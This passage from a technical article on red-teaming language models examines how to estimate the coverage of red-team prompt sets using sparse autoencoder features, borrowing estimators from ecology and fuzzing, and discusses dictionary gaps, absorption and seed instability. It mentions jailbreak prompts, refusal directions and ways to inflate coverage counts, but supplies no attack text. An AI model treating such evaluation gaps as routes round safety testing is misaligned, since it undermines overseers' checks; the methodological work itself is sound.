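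Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the Llama features, but together the ten missed only about 1%. The suite tested the other 99% unevenly. Most features scored far below average, and a few, led by ones for English football and for the start of a new conversation, accounted for much of the activation.

Comparing random draws of a fixed size, as in rarefaction, keeps the percentage away from the ceiling. Another way is to count a feature only if it activates on more than one prompt. Suppose that in set A, 900 features activate on exactly one prompt and 450 on exactly two. Requiring at least three prompts cuts the count from 4,500 to 3,150, and coverage of the live features from 30% to 21%. This removes most accidental activations, but it also removes any idea that the red team tried only once or twice, so both figures are worth reporting.

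### Estimating the total from rare features

The features that appear in one or two prompts can also be used to estimate a total from the prompt set itself. This method reached red-teaming through software testing. A fuzzer sends a program a huge number of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Testers can count the branches of code that the inputs have reached, but they don't know how many the fuzzer could reach.

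*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a solution from ecology. A survey of a forest misses some species, and Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species in the sample hold almost all the information about the missing ones. If many species turned up only once, the survey probably missed others just as rare, but if every species turned up dozens of times, it is unlikely to have missed one that is similarly common.

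In the simplest version of the method, each animal belongs to one species. A prompt activates hundreds of features, so the better comparison is with a trap that catches many species at once, where the ecologist records only which species are present. Let n be the number of prompts, S the feature count, Q₁ the number of features that exactly one prompt activates, and Q₂ the number that exactly two prompts activate. The estimate, known as Chao2 after the statistician Anne Chao, is

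$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

When no feature appears exactly twice, Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/2 replaces the last fraction. For set A, the formula adds 900²/(2 × 450), or 900 features, and the factor of 499/500 makes almost no difference. The estimated total is about 5,400, so the 4,500 features in set A are 83% of it.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that each prompt activates feature i with probability pᵢ. Let Q₀ be the number of features that no prompt has activated yet. The expected values are

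$$E[Q_0] = \sum_i (1-p_i)^n$$

$$E[Q_1] = \sum_i n\,p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

$$E[Q_2] = \sum_i \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,p_i^2\,(1-p_i)^{n-2}$$

Each term in the sum for Q₁ is, apart from constants, the square root of the matching terms for Q₀ and Q₂ multiplied together. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how large E[Q₁] can be compared with the other two, and rearranging it gives

$$E[Q_0] \ge \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{E[Q_1]^2}{2\,E[Q_2]}$$

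The two sides are equal only if every feature has the same probability. Otherwise the right-hand side is too small, so Chao2 tends to give a lower bound on the total, and the 83% is probably too high.

*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains why Chao stopped at a lower bound. There is always some chance that the next observation is a new species, and any number of unseen species could share that chance if each is rare enough. Set A's unseen features might be 900 that each appear in about one prompt in 500, or many thousands that are far rarer.

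Unlike ecologists, red teams have a known upper limit, the size of the dictionary. Set A's source cannot activate more features than the dictionary has, and is unlikely to activate many more than the 15,000 live ones. The true total therefore probably lies between about 5,400 and 15,000. It is more honest to report that set A has found somewhere between 30% and 83% of what its source could activate than to report either percentage alone.

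### Good-Turing sample coverage

A related estimate, which goes back to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives set A a far higher percentage. It measures how likely the next observation is to be something new. This probability is the missing mass, which *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) defines as the combined probability of everything that has not appeared in the sample. The estimate is the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

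Each prompt activates many features, so Böhme divides by the total number of feature-prompt pairs, V, instead of the number of prompts. A feature adds one to V for every prompt that activates it. The share of activations that involve features already seen, called the sample coverage, is then approximately

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{Q_1}{V}$$

If set A has 150,000 pairs, or 300 features per prompt on average, its sample coverage is 1 − 900/150,000 = 99.4%.

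The 83% and the 99.4% are consistent because they weight features differently. Chao2 counts every feature equally, however rare it is. Sample coverage weights each feature by how often prompts activate it, and nearly all the features that set A has missed are rare. If the next prompt activates 300 features, on average about 1.8 of them will be new to set A.

Adding 1.8 new features per prompt is a fair number, though a reader could easily take 99.4% to mean that new prompts add almost nothing. If the new features arrived independently, about five out of six new prompts would activate at least one feature that set A had never activated.

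Böhme's main example shows the same contrast. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image library, 63.6 million inputs had followed 4,944 different paths through the code. Of these paths, 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was only about 7 in a million, yet an estimated 78% of paths had been found.

The same example also shows how much the estimated total can change. The estimate was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours, when the fuzzer appeared to have found 98% of them. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate. By the final estimate of 5,408, the fuzzer had found about 94% of the paths after 24 hours.

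The error in the sample coverage is usually small. Skorski gives a formula for it when observations are independent, and for 150,000 independent observations with set A's counts, the typical error is about 0.03 percentage points. But set A's activations come from 500 prompts, about 300 from each, and features in the same prompt tend to occur together, so the real error is probably larger. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of whole prompts would estimate the error better.

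Software testers also use the missing mass to bound risk. If a fuzzer has found no errors, *Assurances in Software Testing (2018)* treats the estimated missing mass as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. The argument works because testers define an error as a separate species, so the first error must be a new species. It fails for feature counts, because a successful attack can activate only features that earlier prompts activated. Sample coverage of 99.4% therefore doesn't mean that the next prompt has at most a 0.6% chance of exposing a new failure.

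A team can calculate such a figure without using any features. If none of 500 prompts has drawn a harmful reply, Laplace's rule of succession, which Böhme also discusses, gives a 1/502 chance, or about 0.2%, that the next prompt from the same source will draw one.

### What another source would find

Chao2 and sample coverage both describe the source of the prompts, meaning the person, model or program that writes them and the instructions it follows. Böhme limits all such claims about a fuzzer to the inputs it can generate. If a red team's source writes only in English, the estimates don't cover attacks in Korean, however many prompts it writes.

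Böhme compares this with a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. In fuzzing, the equivalent may be a part of the program that runs only if a file starts with a particular short code. Until the fuzzer produces that code, its results give no sign that this part exists. A red team could likewise miss a jailbreak that depends on one unusual format.

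A very narrow source gets the highest percentages. In 500 copies of one prompt, no feature appears only once, so Chao2 adds nothing to the count and both estimates are 100%. A varied source can score lower. If 1,500 of set B's features appear in exactly one prompt and 500 in exactly two, its estimated total is about 7,250. Set B has then activated 69% of its estimated total, compared with 83% for set A, although it has activated more features than set A and also has more not yet activated. The estimated totals help in deciding whether to keep drawing from a source, but the percentages would be misleading for ranking prompt sets by diversity.

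Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, apply Chao's approach to prompts and state the same limit. To learn how good a prompt for a given task could become, they collect short fragments, such as "no filler words", that improve a model's performance when added to a prompt. The fragments come from the web, a language model's suggestions and the records of an automatic prompt optimizer. Their estimate of how many fragments are not yet found covers only those that these three sources could produce, and they treat it as a lower bound.

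### Search that learns from its results

The estimates depend on every prompt having the same chance of activating a given feature, and on the prompts being independent of each other. Most automated attackers break both conditions because they use earlier results to decide what to try next. Human red teamers also break them when they copy a trick that worked for a colleague.

Fuzzers usually keep any input that reaches new code and generate further inputs from it. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect of this feedback adaptive bias and defines it as the difference between the number of new code elements a fuzzer finds with its next input and the number it would find without the feedback.

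Adaptive bias can make a search look finished just before a large increase in coverage. In one of Böhme's runs, the inputs had reached 70.5% of the program's statements after 10 minutes. The formula predicted that they would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes, but they reached 83.3%.

Ordinary edits to a prompt set can cause errors in either direction. Suppose the team adds one paraphrase of each prompt in set A, and each paraphrase activates the same features as the original. Every feature that appeared once now appears twice, so Q₁ is zero and the estimated share found rises from 83% to 100%, although the team has found no new features.

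Removing near-duplicates has the opposite effect. If a filter removes one appearance of half of the 450 features that appeared twice, those 225 now appear once. Q₁ rises to 1,125, Q₂ falls to 225, and the estimated number of unseen features rises from 900 to about 2,800. The team should therefore calculate the estimate from the source's raw output, before filtering or expanding it.

Results from software testing suggest that these errors are common. Böhme tested the simpler, one-species version of the estimate on six programs, with ten runs each. For four of them, the estimated total came within 10% of its 100-hour value in the first 12 hours. This shows how soon the estimate settled, but not whether it was right. For the XML library libxml2, the estimated total still rose from about 9,900 paths at 48 hours to about 11,600 at 100 hours. By 800 hours the fuzzer had found about 10,800 paths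 on average, more than the 48-hour estimate.

Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues studied week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of time, coverage leveled off for only one program. For 22 others the plot was a straight line, so each tenfold increase in time added about the same number of branches. They tested seven estimators, including Chao2, and all of them predicted totals that the fuzzers later exceeded.

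*Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimators can be unstable and often overestimate the total when they make no assumption about how common the code elements are. Since errors have now been found in both directions, a red team with an adaptive attacker can't treat even Chao2 as a safe lower bound.

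One proposed remedy is to wait until Q₁ has fallen to the level of Q₂. The paper on coverage feedback describes a hypothesis that adaptive bias has become negligible by then, and a plan to test it by comparing fuzzers with and without feedback. No results have been published so far. Set A, with Q₁ = 900 and Q₂ = 450, would not have reached that point.

A more direct remedy is to stop training the attacker, draw a fresh random sample of prompts from it, and estimate from that sample alone. The result describes the attacker at that point in training. Further training could still lead it to features it now has almost no chance of activating.

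Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose a check that doesn't require knowing the true total. They plan to group a fuzzer's inputs into 15-minute periods and then 60-minute periods and see whether the estimates agree, since the period length is arbitrary. A red team could do the same by treating each prompt as one observation, and then treating each batch of five as one. If batches from the same author or session give a clearly different estimate from random batches, the prompts are not independent.

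### How finely the units divide

An estimated total also depends on the rule for deciding whether two observations are the same thing. Ecologists mostly have agreed species to count, but there are no agreed boundaries between ideas in prompts. Spangher and colleagues treat two fragments from different runs as the same if their words overlap enough, so the overlap threshold affects how many fragments appear only once.

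The same search results can give very different estimates of the total number of ideas, depending on how strictly ideas are matched. Suppose a search finds 100 ideas, each of them twice and in slightly different words. With loose matching, no idea appears only once, and the estimate is 100. With stricter matching, half of the pairs no longer match. That leaves 50 ideas that appear twice and 100 that appear once, and the estimate is 150 + 100²/(2 × 50) = 250. If matching is so strict that no two fragments match, there are 200 ideas that each appear once, and the estimate exceeds 20,000.

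As the units become finer, the estimate can therefore keep growing instead of settling. At the extreme, every prompt is unique, so adding prompts never brings the count closer to the total.

A feature dictionary avoids the matching problem because each numbered feature is the same unit in every prompt. But its developers still decided how finely to divide the activations when they chose its size. A dictionary with a million features will have more narrow ones than a dictionary with 16,384, and narrow features are more likely to appear in only one prompt. The estimate of 5,400 features for set A therefore applies to one particular dictionary, and the same 500 prompts could look far less complete with a larger one.

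## What the dictionary leaves out

A prompt set that activated every feature would cover 100% of the dictionary, but the target model can represent things that no feature stands for. Prompts that differ only in those things activate the same features, so counting features doesn't measure the difference between them.

Suppose activations have three dimensions, and the dictionary has features for the first two axes but not the third. Prompt A produces the activation (1, 1, 0) and prompt B produces (1, 1, 2). Both activate the same two features equally strongly, so the dictionary reconstructs both as (1, 1, 0). This is exact for A but leaves a reconstruction error of (0, 0, 2) for B, which is two thirds of B's squared length. The pair activates 2 distinct features, the same as two copies of A would. But the raw activations are 2 apart, so clustering them could separate the two prompts.

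A dictionary can miss a concept because the concept was too rare in the training text to get its own feature, because a more specific feature absorbed it, or because the model does not represent it as a single direction. Only some of these gaps produce an error that a red team can measure.

### Concepts too rare to earn a feature

Templeton and colleagues looked for missing concepts by prompting Claude 3 Sonnet with text that named one item from a family, such as a London borough. They checked whether any of the five strongest features on the last token had a description specific to that item. The model could list every borough, but even the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

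They also took 100 to 200 items from each of four families (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared each item's frequency in text with its presence in the dictionary. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept whose frequency was above a cutoff slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, the cutoff is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

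Dictionaries miss rare features partly because of how they are trained. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent learns a feature's direction more slowly the less often the feature is active. The paper's method rescales the updates to compensate, and on synthetic data it detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. On Gemma 2 2B, its test scores kept improving up to 524,000 features, while rival designs had mostly leveled off. But nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so these scores can't show whether the method found the rare ones.

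A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, where features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify it. If other prompts had already activated each of these features separately, the combination would add nothing to a count of distinct features. Counting pairs of features that activate on the same prompt would catch some of these cases.

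### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many features a dictionary misses using artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained dictionaries with the same settings, 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time, and compared each true direction with the most similar one in the dictionary.

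The experiment compared four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of activations rather than to each one separately) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true feature directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

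The second test was more realistic, with feature frequencies ranging from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Explained variance therefore did not show that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others.

Rare features have little effect on the training loss. The rarest half of the 3,200 features produce less than 1% of all activations, so a dictionary can leave out all of them and lose almost no explained variance.

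The synthetic task may be harder than the real one in some respects. It has 20 features active at once in only 100 dimensions, whereas real activations have thousands of dimensions and often fewer than 300 active features. The true features also occur independently, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an average similarity to the true features of 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the sparsity setting, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the others. On this benchmark, designs that explained more variance mostly recovered features better, so explained variance can help rank dictionaries. Its absolute level is still misleading, because one Matryoshka dictionary explained 84% of the variance with an average similarity of only 0.38.

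A dictionary's lack of rare features is a particular problem for red-teaming, because red teams look for failures that ordinary use and testing haven't revealed. Suppose two prompt sets share 480 prompts. The first set adds 20 more role-plays on familiar subjects, while the second adds 20 prompts in an obscure notation that occurs once in 100 million tokens. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, even a dictionary with 12 million live features probably has no feature for the notation. The second set could then activate no more features than the first, even though its attack is more novel. Writing more prompts in the notation would not help, because the dictionary would still have no feature for it.

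### Partly random dictionaries on a real model

With a real model, researchers judge dictionaries by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether those tests could detect a bad dictionary by making parts of the dictionary random. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens of web text, and compared four versions:

- **Fully trained** is an ordinary dictionary.
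- **Nearly frozen directions** start out random, and each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen directions** stay random throughout, while the encoder learns when to activate each feature.
- **Frozen encoder** leaves the encoder's directions random, so training changes only the activation thresholds and the directions used for rebuilding.

The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active features per token. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept, such as a profession or a language. Guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

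| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions also fitted the features with nearly frozen directions almost as well as the fully trained ones, with scores of 88% and 90%.

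Korznikov and colleagues correctly conclude that good scores on these tests don't show that a dictionary has found the model's real features, but calling the best version "random" understates how much it learned. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with any concept, because the remaining part can point anywhere. The two versions with fully frozen parts did clearly worse on explained variance and causal editing. Across all the models and layers, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

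Weak tests explain some of the similarity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran standard tests five times on the same dictionary for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score varied so much that a difference between two single runs would have to reach 0.035 to be reliable. In the table, frozen directions score 0.03 below the fully trained version, which is less than that threshold. Chanin also found that two other common tests could give worse scores as training went on, and advises against using them. The most reliable test was a version of the probing test with 113 datasets instead of five.

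TopK dictionaries with random parts also stayed close to the fully trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simplified setup. The evidence for this is weak, because if the tests can barely separate trained from random dictionaries, they could easily miss a real advantage for TopK.

The version with the frozen encoder is the most relevant to a feature count, because the encoder determines which features activate. Its probing score is 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the fully trained dictionary, so random features carry a good deal of information about the text. A red team can use a dictionary with a frozen encoder as a control. If the control ranks the team's prompt sets in the same order as the trained dictionary, the learned features have added nothing to the ranking.

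### Absorbed concepts

A dictionary's feature for a common concept can fail to activate on some examples of that concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on most words starting with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell it. A separate feature for "short" activates instead.

The "short" feature had absorbed part of the general one. Its direction points toward "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the general feature's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Deleting the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but deleting it had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the part that pointed toward "starts with S".

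The sparsity penalty causes this whenever one concept always comes with another. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. Two separate features reconstruct it with two coefficients of 1, for a total of 2. One feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with a single coefficient of √2, about 1.41. The single feature incurs a smaller penalty whether the penalty depends on the number of active features or on the sum of their coefficients.

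Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, more general feature, the dictionary merged the general feature's direction into the specific one and stopped activating the general feature on examples that contained both.

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. Enlarging a dictionary to capture rare concepts can therefore make absorption worse. Absorption also does not mainly affect rare concepts. *C²R* (2026) compared absorption with frequency for the 26 letters, in a dictionary trained with a method designed to reduce absorption. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had low absorption rates, and any overall trend was toward more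 absorption of common letters.

Absorption can mislead a team that uses a coverage report to decide which prompts to write next. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for requests for dangerous instructions and narrower ones for explosives, poisons and hacking. If the narrower features absorb the general one, a prompt set about those three subjects may never activate the general feature. The report would list it as missed, and the team might write more prompts for a concept that every prompt already contains.

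For the few concepts that matter most, a team can train a simple linear classifier on the raw activations without relying on the dictionary. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling test, no dictionary feature performed as well as such classifiers. But a classifier needs labeled examples, so it works only for concepts the team already has in mind.

### Structure that single directions do not fit

Some concepts vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week around a loop, and that ages, temperatures and colors also form smooth curves or surfaces. A small group of features could in principle describe every position on such a shape, but dictionaries tend to split it among many features, some of which respond to one small region while others overlap.

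A feature count can be too high if the dictionary splits one concept into several features. A red team could write the same request about people of ten different ages and activate several age features, although the idea behind the attack hasn't changed. A low reconstruction error doesn't rule this out, because the split features together may reconstruct the activations well.

Other structure does leave an error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how well a fixed linear formula could predict the error from the activation, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. If a dictionary only lacks some directions, such a formula should do well. In the three-dimensional example, the formula keeps the third coordinate and sets the other two to zero, which predicts the error exactly.

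The best linear formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors, depending on the dictionary. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features had less of this linear error, as expected if they were learning missing features, but the nonlinear remainder stayed about the same size. Gao and colleagues had already found that reconstruction error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow, and the nonlinear part may explain much of the error that remains.

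Engels and colleagues then trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to describe. The gap is small, so the linear part probably isn't made up only of missing features, and the nonlinear part may contain some. Adding either part back to the rebuilt activations improved the target model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

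Better encoding doesn't solve the problem either. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of existing features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

### Dependence on the training text

What counts as rare depends on the text used to train the dictionary, and red-team prompts are unlike most web text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two dictionaries for the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on a general collection of mostly web text, and the other on conversations with chatbots.

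The study tested how well each dictionary represented refusal. Earlier work had found a single refusal direction in chat models by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. It took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to approximate this direction better than one feature from the chat dictionary did. The chat dictionary's two most relevant features activated at the end of harmful requests. The web dictionary's two activated on template markers and on line breaks in text about chemistry. Its closest match to the refusal direction responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", whether or not anyone was making a request.

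Explained variance barely reflected this failure. On chat text, the web dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the chat dictionary explained 81%. A red team that saw only these figures might consider the web dictionary good enough, although it has no clear feature that distinguishes a harmful request from a harmful word.

The training text also mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on chat text with the base model's activations represented refusal better than one trained on web text with the chat model's activations. A dictionary adapted to a chat model may therefore still be unsuitable, so the team should check what text its developers used. The evidence comes from one small model, with one dictionary per combination of text and model version, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or dictionaries.

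### Reporting the error for each prompt

Every feature count should come with a measure of how much the dictionary failed to rebuild. For a prompt with activations x₁, x₂ and so on, the explained variance is

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here μ is the average activation on a reference corpus, which should be the same for every prompt. The sums should skip the first position, because its very large activation could hide errors at other positions.

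A single figure for the whole set can hide a prompt that the dictionary explains poorly. If the set contains 99 copies of prompt A and one of prompt B from the three-dimensional example, and μ is zero, the dictionary explains 98% of the variance in the whole set but only 33% for B. Reporting the lowest values as well as the average would reveal B, which is the prompt most worth reading.

Some gaps still don't show up in per-prompt figures. Absorption adds no reconstruction error, because one feature reconstructs what two would have. A missing concept also has little effect if it makes up a small part of the activation. If refusal accounts for 2% of the variance in a prompt's activations, losing it entirely lowers the figure by only two percentage points.

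A team can also flag prompts that are unusual in other ways. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine reconstruction error with how surprising the active features are:

$$E(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

In this formula, s is the median error on the dictionary's training text, fᵢ(x) is the coefficient of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. A feature with a coefficient of 1 adds 6.9 to the score if one training example in a thousand activates it, but only 2.2 if one in ten does. Suresh and colleagues report that dictionaries flag successful jailbreak prompts as unusual.

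Their results also show that typos can inflate a feature count. They trained a small model on children's stories without typos, then tested it on stories with a typo in every word. The misspelled stories activated nearly 30% more features. Typos also increased the number of active features in Llama 3.1 8B. A red team could therefore raise its feature count by misspelling its prompts. Typos do affect performance, reducing Llama's accuracy on exam questions from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words contained them, but a misspelled attack is rarely a new idea. Adding random typos to an existing prompt set would show how much of a difference between two counts could come from spelling alone.

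An unusual score is therefore a reason to read a prompt, but it doesn't prove that the prompt contains a new attack. The score should be compared with those of ordinary prompts of similar length, because dictionaries reconstruct tokens near the start of a text more accurately than later ones. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text for this reason. They also found that large and small dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly, so a small public dictionary may be enough to find the difficult prompts.

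Two prompts can have equally large errors even when the dictionary misses different things in each. Suppose prompt C produces the activation (1, 1, −2). It activates the same features as B, and its error is as large as B's but points in the opposite direction. Clustering the error vectors, as one would cluster whole activations, would separate B from C and show how many kinds of structure the dictionary has missed.

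Engels and colleagues found that errors are partly predictable, which suggests that such clusters could be meaningful, but they did not test this on red-team prompts. However, the rebuilt activations in their study were about 10% shorter than the originals. Part of each error therefore points along the activation itself, so clusters of errors could partly repeat clusters of whole activations. Rescaling the rebuilt activations to the length of the originals before subtracting would reduce this overlap.

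### Training on relevant text

The most direct remedy is to train a dictionary on text like the prompts. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a dictionary trained on 100 million tokens of user instructions, without replies, represented refusal more accurately than one trained on 400 million tokens of general text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found similar benefits in medicine, where dictionaries trained only on medical text explained more of the variance than general ones. A larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear, as one would expect if the training had added missing features but left the structure that features don't capture.

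A new dictionary has new features, so its counts aren't comparable with earlier ones. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) avoids this by keeping the original dictionary fixed and training a second one on its reconstruction errors for text from the new domain. A red team could keep reporting the original feature count and list the second dictionary's count beside it. The second dictionary will not capture all of the error, though. When Engels and colleagues trained dictionaries on parts of the error, more than half of the variance remained unexplained.

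Specializing a dictionary can also make it worse on other text. The chat dictionary explained 74% of the variance in general text, compared with 81% for a dictionary trained on general text, so a dictionary trained only on known attacks could do worse on prompts that borrow from code, chemistry or fiction. The training text should not come from just one of the prompt sets being compared, because the dictionary would then have more features for that set's ideas. As with RACC's calibration set, the training text can include only known kinds of attack, so the team should keep reading the prompts with the largest reconstruction errors.

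## How the result changes with the seed and size of the dictionary

A prompt set's feature count can change even if the prompts and the target model stay the same, because the dictionary's features depend on its size and on its seed, the random starting point of its training.

### Matching features between dictionaries

Feature numbers don't carry over from one dictionary to another, so researchers have to work out which features correspond. They usually compare decoder directions, the directions that features add to the rebuilt activation. Most of the studies below treat two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This threshold is well above chance, since two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small almost never have a similarity above 0.2.

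There are two common ways to pair the features:

- **Nearest matching** pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so several features can have the same partner.
- **One-to-one matching** gives every feature a different partner and chooses the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible.

Suppose one dictionary has features a and b, and another has p and q. Feature a has a similarity of 0.9 with p and 0.2 with q, while b has a similarity of 0.8 with p and 0.3 with q. Nearest matching pairs both a and b with p, so both have a match. One-to-one matching pairs a with p and b with q. The similarity of b and q is too low to count, so only a has a match.

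Features with similar directions also tend to activate on the same tokens. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured this for matched features in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. With 64 or 128 active features per token, the median correlation was 0.90 between matched features and at most 0.03 between a feature and its second-best match.

### How many features reappear

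Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features one-to-one between dictionaries trained with different seeds. They matched once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared between two seeds. In dictionaries of 32,768 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared.

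They then trained nine dictionaries for Pythia. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a match, using nearest matching on decoder directions. The average share was about 75%, but few features were near it. Roughly half of the features (45% or 52%, depending on the table) reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 8% or 10% reappeared in at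 most 5%.

The 30% and 75% figures measure almost the same quantity, because the average reappearance rate equals the average share of features that have a match in another dictionary. The choice between nearest and one-to-one matching doesn't explain the gap, since it made almost no difference in either study. But Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree, and the two studies examined different models, different parts of those models and dictionaries of very different sizes. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and rose with longer training. So neither figure is a general rate that a red team could apply to its own dictionary.

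Other studies show how widely the rate can vary:

- Lim and colleagues trained three dictionaries at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia 70M. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features appeared in all three dictionaries. With 128 it was 56%, and with 256 only 3%, partly because most features in those dictionaries were rarely or never active.
- *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features of image models by their effect on the output instead of their direction. Of 640 sampled features, 50, 211 and 368 carried over to all four other seeds in its three settings, or 8%, 33% and 58%.
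- Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a consistency of 0.80 with TopK dictionaries. This is an average similarity, not a share of features. An average of 0.80 could mean that three quarters of the features have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest have 0.35.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this confusion by separately defining the average similarity, the share of features with similarity above 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test.

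The sparsity rule matters too. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries agree less across seeds than ReLU ones, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2:

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Explained variance | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
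| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

A more stable dictionary is not necessarily more accurate. In this table, the more stable designs explain less of the variance. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests with known features, TopK recovered far more of those features than JumpReLU, although TopK is the less stable of the two in the table.

These studies may overstate how well independently made dictionaries agree. Within each comparison, every run used the same text in the same order, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes features easier to match. Dictionaries from two developers would also differ in their training text.

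### What the unstable features are like

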